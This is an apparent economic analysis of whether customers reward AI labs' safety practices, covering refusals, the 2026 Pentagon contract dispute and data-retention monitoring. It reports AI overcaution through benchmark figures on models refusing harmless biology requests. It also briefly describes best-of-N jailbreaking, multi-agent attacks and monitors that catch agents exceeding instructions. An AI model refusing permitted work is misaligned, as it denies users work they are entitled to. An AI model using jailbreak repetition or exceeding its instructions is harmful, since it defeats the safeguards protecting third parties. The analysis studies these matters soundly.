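The economic models predict that customers will reward vendors for reducing hallucinations. These results suggest that customers reward vendors for giving more correct answers, and that a vendor may lose goodwill if it reduces hallucinations by declining to answer. However, nobody in the experiment had to act on a false answer. A lawyer who had submitted an invented citation to a court would presumably rate refusals more favorably.

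### Refusals on safety grounds

Safety refusals seem to annoy users even more. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Models that refused for ethical reasons won less often than those that refused for technical reasons or gave a standard answer. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, an ethical refusal cut a model's win rate from 36 percent to 8 percent.

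The vote does not measure whether the refusal was right. If a user asks for something dangerous and one of two models provides it, the user will probably vote for that model. Prompts that trigger ethical refusals also differ from ordinary ones, and the people who write them may be testing a model's limits.

Kireyev got around the second problem by using the fact that model outputs are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared conversations with nearly identical opening prompts to estimate how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message. For 7 of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, a refusal reduced that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

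The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an older open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted estimate was only about 3 points. People who write risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. The penalty shrank across successive versions of GPT-4, from 17 points for the March 2023 version to 10 for the January 2024 version.

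These estimates come from older models on research platforms that attract enthusiasts, and they measure whether users sent another message, not whether they cancelled a subscription. Users who sent another message were not necessarily satisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the written replies to a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment with 480 people in which giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The model's response strategy explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the motive of the person asking explained almost none. If users judge a refusal mainly by how helpful it is to them, a lab can make its safeguards annoy users less by offering general information when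 it refuses, but it should not expect much credit for refusing people with harmful motives.

Some users choose a model for its looser rules. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, although only 26 people answered the question. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) models how refusal policies affect vendors' market shares, allowing for refusals to change both which model people use and what they ask. Refusals could therefore drive away users who never appear in a lab's records because they took their riskier questions elsewhere.

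### Refusals of harmless biology requests

Whether this pressure harms outsiders depends on which refusals a lab gives up. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 biology prompts. The prompts came in sets of three, which asked for the same kind of protein design work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin. A separate set contained 15 requests so clearly harmful that any well-designed model should refuse them. The table shows the refusal rates for seven of the models.

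| Model | Harmless target | Dual-use target | Clearly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

A buyer who took frequent refusals as a sign of care would rank Kimi K2.6 first, even though it barely distinguished harmless targets from dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues measure this distinction by subtracting a model's refusal rate for harmless targets from its rate for dual-use targets. Grok 4.20 did best, at 79 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67 and Opus 4.7 only 23. The measure is imperfect because the dual-use prompts described legitimate research, and a lab might have good reasons to allow some of it.

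Grok refused every clearly harmful request and almost none of the harmless ones, so a biologist would seldom notice the safeguard. This suggests that the conflict between customers and third-party safety depends partly on how precisely filters target harmful requests. Customers who complain about refusals could push a lab to target its filters better, which would leave outsiders no less safe, or to remove them, which is cheaper. Weidener and colleagues note that labs now compete openly on how seldom they refuse harmless requests. A falling refusal rate alone does not show whether a lab has improved its filters or removed them.

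Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the number of prompts refused most of the time rose by 23, and 21 of the additional prompts involved harmless targets. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the change added no protection on this test. The change is hard to explain as a response to customers. Menlo's estimate of Anthropic's share of business API spending still rose in 2026, which suggests that a lab can annoy biologists without losing many sales overall. Biology is probably a small part of Anthropic's business.

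### From individuals to companies

Almost everyone in these experiments was choosing for themselves, so the results apply best to companies whose revenue depends on keeping individual users, such as makers of companion apps and customer-service chatbots. As Kireyev points out, these companies usually use a model through a vendor's API and cannot change how it refuses. If refusals drive their users away, they have a commercial reason to choose a more permissive model, whatever their managers think about safety.

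Companies that automate their work could react more strongly to refusals than individuals do. Someone who meets a refusal in a chat can rephrase the question or try another model. But Weidener and colleagues warn that when an AI agent is running a sequence of steps, such as designing a protein and then simulating it, one refusal ends the whole process. A drug company would therefore have good reason to avoid a model that refuses three-quarters of harmless design requests. A bank might never notice those refusals, and might even want its customer chatbot to refuse more often, because an unsuitable answer could embarrass the bank.

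The dollar values are a poor guide to what companies would pay. An employee who values privacy at $11.20 a month is thinking about embarrassment or personal risk, while an employer may be protecting trade secrets or client records under a legal duty. Companies probably place a higher value on data protection, and some negotiate over data retention, which individuals rarely can. They may also care less about price, which was the most common reason for choices in Zou's experiment but ranked well down the list for large companies in Morning Consult's survey.

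Who pays also varies by product. In Zou's sample, individuals bought 79 percent of ChatGPT's paid plans, compared with 67 percent of Claude's and 28 percent of Copilot's. Many Copilot users didn't choose it, so Microsoft learns of their trust in it or irritation with its refusals only if they tell the person at work who chose it.

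## Spending data and the Pentagon dispute of 2026

At the end of February 2026, Anthropic lost a large government contract because it would not drop two limits on how the customer could use Claude. OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours. The episode changed both labs' reputations over a weekend, much faster than either could change its products. This makes it close to a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that helps them separate the effect of reputation from the effect of product changes.

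### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude was already in use on classified networks when the dispute began. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27, 2026, to drop the exceptions.

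Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, which he thought might one day be necessary but which current models were too unreliable to control.

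*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. After that order, Hegseth announced on X that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, who had publicly supported Anthropic's position, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network.

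The dispute was about permitted uses of a model, not Claude's filters against biological weapons or Anthropic's tests for loss of control, so the public's reaction is only indirect evidence of demand for those safeguards. The surveillance limit protected third parties who might be watched, while the weapons limit also protected the Pentagon as the buyer. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* that a military using such unreliable models in weapons would kill its own troops. She also blamed Anthropic for years of hype about what the models could do.

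### The reaction among app users

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. From that Saturday to March 3, uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous month. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent on the Saturday.

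Claude's American downloads grew 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent on the Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On Monday, March 2, it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, grew only 9 percent over the same period, so a general rise in interest in AI apps cannot explain most of Claude's gain. Some of the new users also paid, since Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on the Friday and 25 percent on the Saturday.

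These percentages are large partly because they measure daily changes. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT's American daily users fell 13 percent on the Saturday, but Lee put them only 2 percent below the previous week. On the Monday, its worldwide daily users rose 3 percent, while Claude's rose 10 percent, a gain equal to less than 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's audience. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so the 295 percent figure cannot show what share of users left.

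It is unclear how long the reaction lasted. Sensor Tower's published figures end on March 3, and someone who deleted an app in anger could have reinstalled it later. The best later evidence is Zou's June survey, in which most participants still used ChatGPT and few had Claude as their main assistant. Claude may have kept many of its new users, but the boycott had not displaced ChatGPT.

People had several reasons to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Others accused Altman of opportunism. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memories from other chatbots, which made switching easier.

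Advertising also complicates the explanation for Claude's rise. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top 10 since. If so, the dispute lifted Claude only a few places. But Lee reported that Claude had climbed more than 20 places since February 22, which means it was outside the top 20 that day. The two may have used different charts. If Lee's figure is right, the dispute accounts for more of the rise.

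Even with these caveats, many people apparently changed apps because of a contract they were not party to, which the simple externality model does not predict. They might still have been protecting themselves, because any American could be a target of domestic surveillance. The issue was also unusually easy to understand, and it pitted a company against a divisive president. Users would probably not respond the same way if a lab quietly weakened its biology filter.

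### How many more businesses paid for Claude

Ramp, the corporate card company, reports each month what share of its American business customers paid each AI vendor. A business counts if it paid the vendor any amount that month, whether for one subscription or a million dollars of API use.

Anthropic's share was already growing before the dispute. According to Ramp, it rose from 14.3 percent in October 2025 (*AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*) to 16.7 percent in December and 19.5 percent in January (*Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). It then reached 24.4 percent in February (*How did Anthropic do it?*), 30.6 percent in March (*What drives AI adoption?*) and 34.4 percent in April (*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*).

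The designation came on February 27, too late to have had much effect on that month's gain of 4.9 percentage points. March was the first full month in which businesses could respond, and Anthropic gained another 6.2 points. How much of that gain resulted from the dispute depends on what would have happened without it, so the table compares three assumptions, starting from February's 24.4 percent.

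| Assumed growth without the dispute | Expected share in March | Actual minus expected, March | Expected share in April | Actual minus expected, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January's gain of 2.8 points each month | 27.2% | +3.4 points | 30.0% | +4.4 points |
| February's gain of 4.9 points each month | 29.3% | +1.3 points | 34.2% | +0.2 points |
| February's growth rate of 25 percent each month | 30.5% | +0.1 points | 38.2% | −3.8 points |

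The middle assumption seems the most reasonable. The first requires growth to fall sharply just after its best month, and the third could not continue for long, because every business would be paying Anthropic before the end of the year. Under the middle assumption, the dispute might account for about 1.3 points in March, or roughly one-fifth of that month's gain. By the end of April, there is almost no additional gain for the dispute to explain.

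Even those 1.3 points may not be due to the dispute. The share of businesses paying for any AI product rose 2.8 points in March, compared with 0.8 in February, so more new buyers were entering the market. In Ramp's data, Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. If that rate held, the increase in new buyers would have raised Anthropic's share even without the dispute.

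The comparison measures the net effect of everything that happened to Anthropic that month. The government's threat may have frightened away some businesses while the publicity attracted others. If so, the publicity helped more than the table suggests. Anthropic also had too little computing power to meet demand, and the outages and usage limits that annoyed customers in the spring may have hidden a lasting gain. But these possibilities are hard to measure, and the data can be explained without them.

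There is little sign of a business boycott of OpenAI in March either. Its share was 35.2 percent, compared with 34.4 or 35.4 percent in February, depending on which of Ramp's posts is used to calculate the February figure. OpenAI's share had fallen in both January and February, before it signed the deal. It fell more sharply in April, by 2.9 points. Some businesses might have waited until then for their contracts to end before leaving, but Ramp later changed its method in a way that casts doubt on the size of the April fall.

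Most businesses that adopted Claude early in the year kept ChatGPT. In January, about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and about 4 percent of each company's customers cancelled per month. The overlap had probably shrunk by spring. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52 percent of businesses using either vendor used both. Combined with the April shares, this implies that about 66 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Some businesses therefore seem to have moved to Claude alone, though these figures don't show why.

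### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early February, according to its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The release could affect most of February's purchases and all of March's. The Super Bowl advertisements followed shortly after, so the effects of the release and the advertisements are difficult to separate even from each other.

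Coding tools were probably more important than either. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was popular with engineers well before the dispute, and the investors' surveys also attribute the company's growth to its models' capabilities. By October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. An engineering manager choosing a coding agent may have sympathised with Anthropic's position, but would have had a reason to consider Claude regardless.

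Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thought performance was only part of the explanation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was cheaper and roughly as good, yet businesses still wanted more from Anthropic than it could supply. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", and pointed out that the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had started using it after the backlash against OpenAI.

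This is a plausible way for a safety reputation to influence purchasing decisions. But the February figures that prompted Kharazian's suggestion almost entirely predate the backlash. Coolness could also have come from the advertisements or from engineers who recommended Claude to their colleagues. In that case, a competitor trying to learn from Anthropic's success might copy its marketing but not its safety practices.

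Ramp's data covers only its own customers, and many large corporations use other systems. When Anthropic took the lead in that data in April, an OpenAI spokesperson objected in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* that customers don't pay for OpenAI's large business deals by credit card. Ramp does, however, include payments by invoice.

A vendor's share of businesses is also a poor guide to its revenue. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from that group. If a thousand small firms had each bought a few Claude subscriptions out of sympathy, Anthropic's share of businesses would have risen noticeably while its revenue barely changed.

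### The series after April

Ramp changed its method in June to capture more of what large businesses spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put Anthropic at 41 percent in May and OpenAI at 39.5 percent. Ramp reported that Anthropic had gained 2.5 points in a month and OpenAI had lost 0.1. Comparing the new figures with those from the old method would wrongly suggest that both companies had gained about 7 points.

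Subtracting those changes gives April shares of 38.5 percent for Anthropic and 39.6 percent for OpenAI. The new method therefore raised Anthropic's April share by 4.1 points and OpenAI's by 7.3, which suggests OpenAI was partly right that the old method missed its customers. Under the new method, Anthropic took the lead in May rather than April, although Ramp described it as "remaining" the leader in May.

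The table shows the figures under the new method. Those for April are the implied ones, and those for August include Ramp's later revision.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 38.5% | 39.6% | −1.1 points |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 points |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 points |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 points |
| August | 43.5% | 39.5% | 4.0 points |
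| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

The June and July figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. For August, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* first reported 43.8 percent for Anthropic and 39.8 percent for OpenAI. Ramp (2026) later lowered both figures by 0.3 points in its live index. That revision is about as large as Anthropic's reported gain for the month, so small monthly changes mean very little. The October figures appeared in November.

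The revision's more complete data on large businesses could also somewhat change the comparison of March with February, although that comparison is internally consistent because it uses the old method throughout. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the updated series in general terms. In that series, Anthropic's growth still accelerated sharply in early 2026, while OpenAI's share levelled off after most of 2025 and did not collapse. The large fall in OpenAI's share in April may have been partly a product of the old method.

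Anthropic's monthly gains shrank over the summer, and OpenAI recovered some ground in September, when it gained 1.1 points to Anthropic's 0.2. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reports that Kharazian attributed the recovery to OpenAI's products for developers and to customers' objections to the cost and data-storage terms of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model. By October, Anthropic had restored its lead. Kharazian's explanations do not involve the Pentagon dispute, and the dispute had no obvious effect on these later changes.

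Spending on tokens changed more sharply. Among businesses that use Ramp's tool to track it, Anthropic's share rose from 51.3 percent in the last full week of September to 60.5 percent four weeks later, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent. OpenAI's average price per token fell 42 percent over those weeks, while Anthropic's fell 16 percent, so OpenAI's price cuts probably explain much of the change.

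SpaceXAI, which Ramp previously tracked as xAI, grew fastest in October. Its share of businesses rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent, twice Anthropic's gain in percentage points. The company had scored poorly on both outside ratings of AI labs' safety in 2025. Kharazian attributed its rise to its coding product, a popular consumer agent and abundant computing power, and compared its path to Anthropic's. Its rise suggests that a lab can grow this way without a reputation for safety.

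### How closely OpenAI's contract matched Anthropic's limits

OpenAI's revision of its contract was the clearest response to public pressure. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, OpenAI said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. OpenAI listed the same two prohibitions as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

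The contract's wording was weaker than that list suggested. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention information the government buys. The prohibition might therefore not have covered location records and browsing histories from data brokers, the examples Amodei had given two days earlier.

On March 2, three days after announcing the deal, Altman announced an amendment. The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a further agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it.

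People at OpenAI connected the change to the criticism. Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Noam Brown, a researcher there, acknowledged in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* that the original language had left legitimate questions unanswered, especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

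Customers were only part of the pressure. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* mentions employees who publicly questioned the deal as well as users who cancelled their accounts. Policy experts had criticised it too. OpenAI also couldn't have learned much about lost revenue in three days, so it was probably responding to the prospect of lasting damage to its reputation. Even so, few cases fit the race-to-the-top account better, because one lab took a public position, people rewarded it, and a rival moved closer to that position almost immediately, without any new law.

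How close it came depends on the limit.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes, subject to the contract's terms |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Data the government buys | A main reason for the limit | Covered explicitly |
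| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with current models | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |

The amended terms' limits on surveillance are arguably broader than Anthropic's because they cover more than mass surveillance. But they apply only to intentional or deliberate acts. If analysts collected Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target, the Pentagon might argue that the surveillance was not deliberate. It is also unclear whether the reference to applicable laws adds a restriction or permits whatever those laws already allow.

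The terms on weapons were weaker, and the amendment did not change them. The contractual prohibition applies only to weapons over which Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a limit that did not depend on Pentagon policy. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military will probably be able to use OpenAI's technology in autonomous weapons.

OpenAI responds that its models will run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. It also keeps control of the software that screens requests, will have security-cleared staff involved, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI maintains that the contract is tied to the relevant laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting them later. These protections could make OpenAI's limits easier to enforce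 than a usage policy alone. But outsiders cannot inspect a classified system to check whether the protections work, and The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's shifting explanations had raised further doubts.

The pressure therefore led OpenAI to copy Anthropic in substance on the use of purchased data, but not on weapons. Users could see that OpenAI had added a ban on domestic surveillance, but they had to read the contract language closely to find the remaining differences, so OpenAI had less reason to go further.

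### A large customer punishes the limits

The Pentagon, which bought Claude for military use, wanted fewer restrictions. The $200 million contract that Anthropic lost was small for the company, at about 0.4 percent of the $47 billion in annual recurring revenue that PitchBook reported for June. But replacing it with individual subscriptions would take about 830,000 people paying an illustrative $20 a month for a full year. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in early March, though many of them presumably used the free version.

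The designation put more revenue at risk than the contract alone because it also affected companies that sell to the Pentagon. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other providers. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, and Amodei read the formal notice as covering only Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts. On that reading, a contractor could still use Claude for its other business, although a cautious one might avoid Claude altogether.

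It is debatable whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for the limits themselves, because it soon accepted similar language from OpenAI. A Pentagon official told Axios that the amendment showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, and accused Anthropic of refusing reasonable discussion because of personal vendettas. But OpenAI had accepted the general right to all lawful uses that Anthropic rejected, and the Pentagon's statement on the designation called that right the fundamental principle at stake. Rivals could conclude that the Pentagon will accept a vendor's restrictions if they stay close to existing law.

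Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In the first rulings, Judge Rita Lin in California sided with Anthropic on one designation on March 26, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other on April 8 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

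The final rulings split in the same way. In August the California court found the first designation unlawful. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

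Under the September ruling, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did, risks losing sales to defence contractors as well as the contract itself. It would have to weigh that risk against a gain in public goodwill that was obvious in the app stores for a few days but is hard to find in business spending.

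## When buyers object to a safety practice: data retention and misuse monitoring

The Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use Claude. In the same year, a wider group of buyers objected to a safeguard that recorded their use without restricting it. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its strongest models be stored for 30 days so it could look for misuse, even for business customers who had zero data retention. Less than three months later, it let eligible customers return to zero data retention while it built a different system.

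### Why detecting misuse takes logs

A vendor that offers zero data retention can still check each request for signs of misuse, but it then discards the request, so an attacker can get around the check by splitting up the work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator could have good reasons for asking either question.

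Attackers can also rely on repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot connect the attempts, but a system with a few weeks of logs could flag the account early.

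Real attacks now span multiple agents and sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

For a bank or law firm, a vendor's log is a second copy of its most sensitive material. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Many companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports.

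The buyer and outsiders share the benefits of monitoring. If thieves steal a bank's login details and use its Claude account, the bank wants to know. If they use the account to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the damage. The bank bears the burden of the log in both cases, so the economic models predict that it would resist monitoring.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, starting with Claude Fable 5. It covered what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, named after Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks some of Fable's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

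Only customers with zero data retention had to change anything. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, and zero retention remained available on its older models. A bank that wanted to keep its privacy terms therefore couldn't use the best model.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. For customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the data stayed with the cloud provider.

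In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The company nonetheless called retention essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic presents safety as a selling point, but customers who like a vendor's reputation for care may still dislike a particular precaution.

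### Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton

The best-known account of the backlash is The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*, published on September 14. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) gives the details. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence and intelligence contractor, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the models through its own products.

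It is unclear whether Palantir got the guarantee. TMTPost's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型* says that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to promise it for all models, while Reuters mentions only the demand. Both outlets summarised a report by The Information, which relied on people familiar with the matter, so the many stories about these restrictions are a single piece of evidence. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

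The retention rule also may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. The report appeared two weeks after Anthropic had offered eligible customers a way out of the rule, and by then customers had a broader fear that the labs would learn from their intellectual property. OpenAI had no similar rule, but it faced the same suspicion after claims that it might have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem. Both labs say they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. They do collect metadata about how customers use their products, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* notes that it is hard to find out exactly what that metadata contains.

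Customers have some reason to be suspicious, because the labs want more of their data. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need data from industries such as finance and biotech to develop superhuman AI in those fields, and that many companies are wary of providing it. When such a vendor asks to store a customer's conversations for safety reasons, the customer cannot easily check that safety is the only reason.

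Some buyers may also have had commercial motives. Nvidia makes a competing family of models. Meta and Microsoft were trying to depend less on other companies' AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026).

The dispute shows up faintly in spending data. Ramp's economist cited objections to Fable's data-storage terms as one of several reasons for OpenAI's small recovery in September. Nvidia and Booz Allen reportedly restricted some kinds of work but did not drop Anthropic. Companies with several vendors would be expected to respond this way, and the change would barely affect a count of paying customers.

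### How OpenAI responded

Anthropic's risk report had identified the main danger as competitors not following its lead. About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI, its largest competitor, declined to follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that some recent deployments had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but customers would have known which company it meant.

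OpenAI still agreed that the most serious risks may appear only across several interactions, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to detect them. The customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems analyse them. If these systems find a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

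OpenAI pursued the same goal as Anthropic but rejected its method, and used the difference to attract customers. Reuters reports that Microsoft also used fears about data to promote isolated cloud environments and its own AI products. Google was involved in the dispute mainly because it offers Claude through its cloud.

OpenAI's promise has exceptions. Like Anthropic, it keeps logs of ordinary API use for up to 30 days by default, and customers need approval for zero retention. Its current terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention on particular models from particular customers, with written notice. In one form of withdrawal, OpenAI stores the conversations encrypted, and people review them only if the law requires it. In a stricter form, for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read conversations that automated systems have flagged. OpenAI can therefore make the same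 change for a single customer that Anthropic made for all of its zero-retention customers at once.

The choice mattered more once OpenAI had a comparably powerful model. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

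### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that Anthropic would allow monitoring on customer-owned infrastructure, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Anthropic formally announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1.

Anthropic probably did not copy the design from OpenAI. Anthropic said it had developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that the company had worked with customers in highly regulated industries for months. The two labs sell to the same kinds of companies and seem to have heard the same complaints. OpenAI's preview may still have affected when Anthropic announced its system and how generous it was in the meantime.

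EFS works roughly as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this activity for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.
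3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses.
4. The customer's security team investigates.

The participating customers influenced most of these choices. They included Mastercard, Visa, Comcast and members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic reports that they generally accepted the value of monitoring, and many already monitored their own employees. They objected to another company holding the data and to its staff reading it. Individual users in Zou's experiment would also pay the most to avoid human review of conversations.

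The table compares the original rule with the two systems that store data with the customer. The EFS column assumes the customer has turned on all three optional features: the customer's own storage, the customer's own keys and fully automated review.

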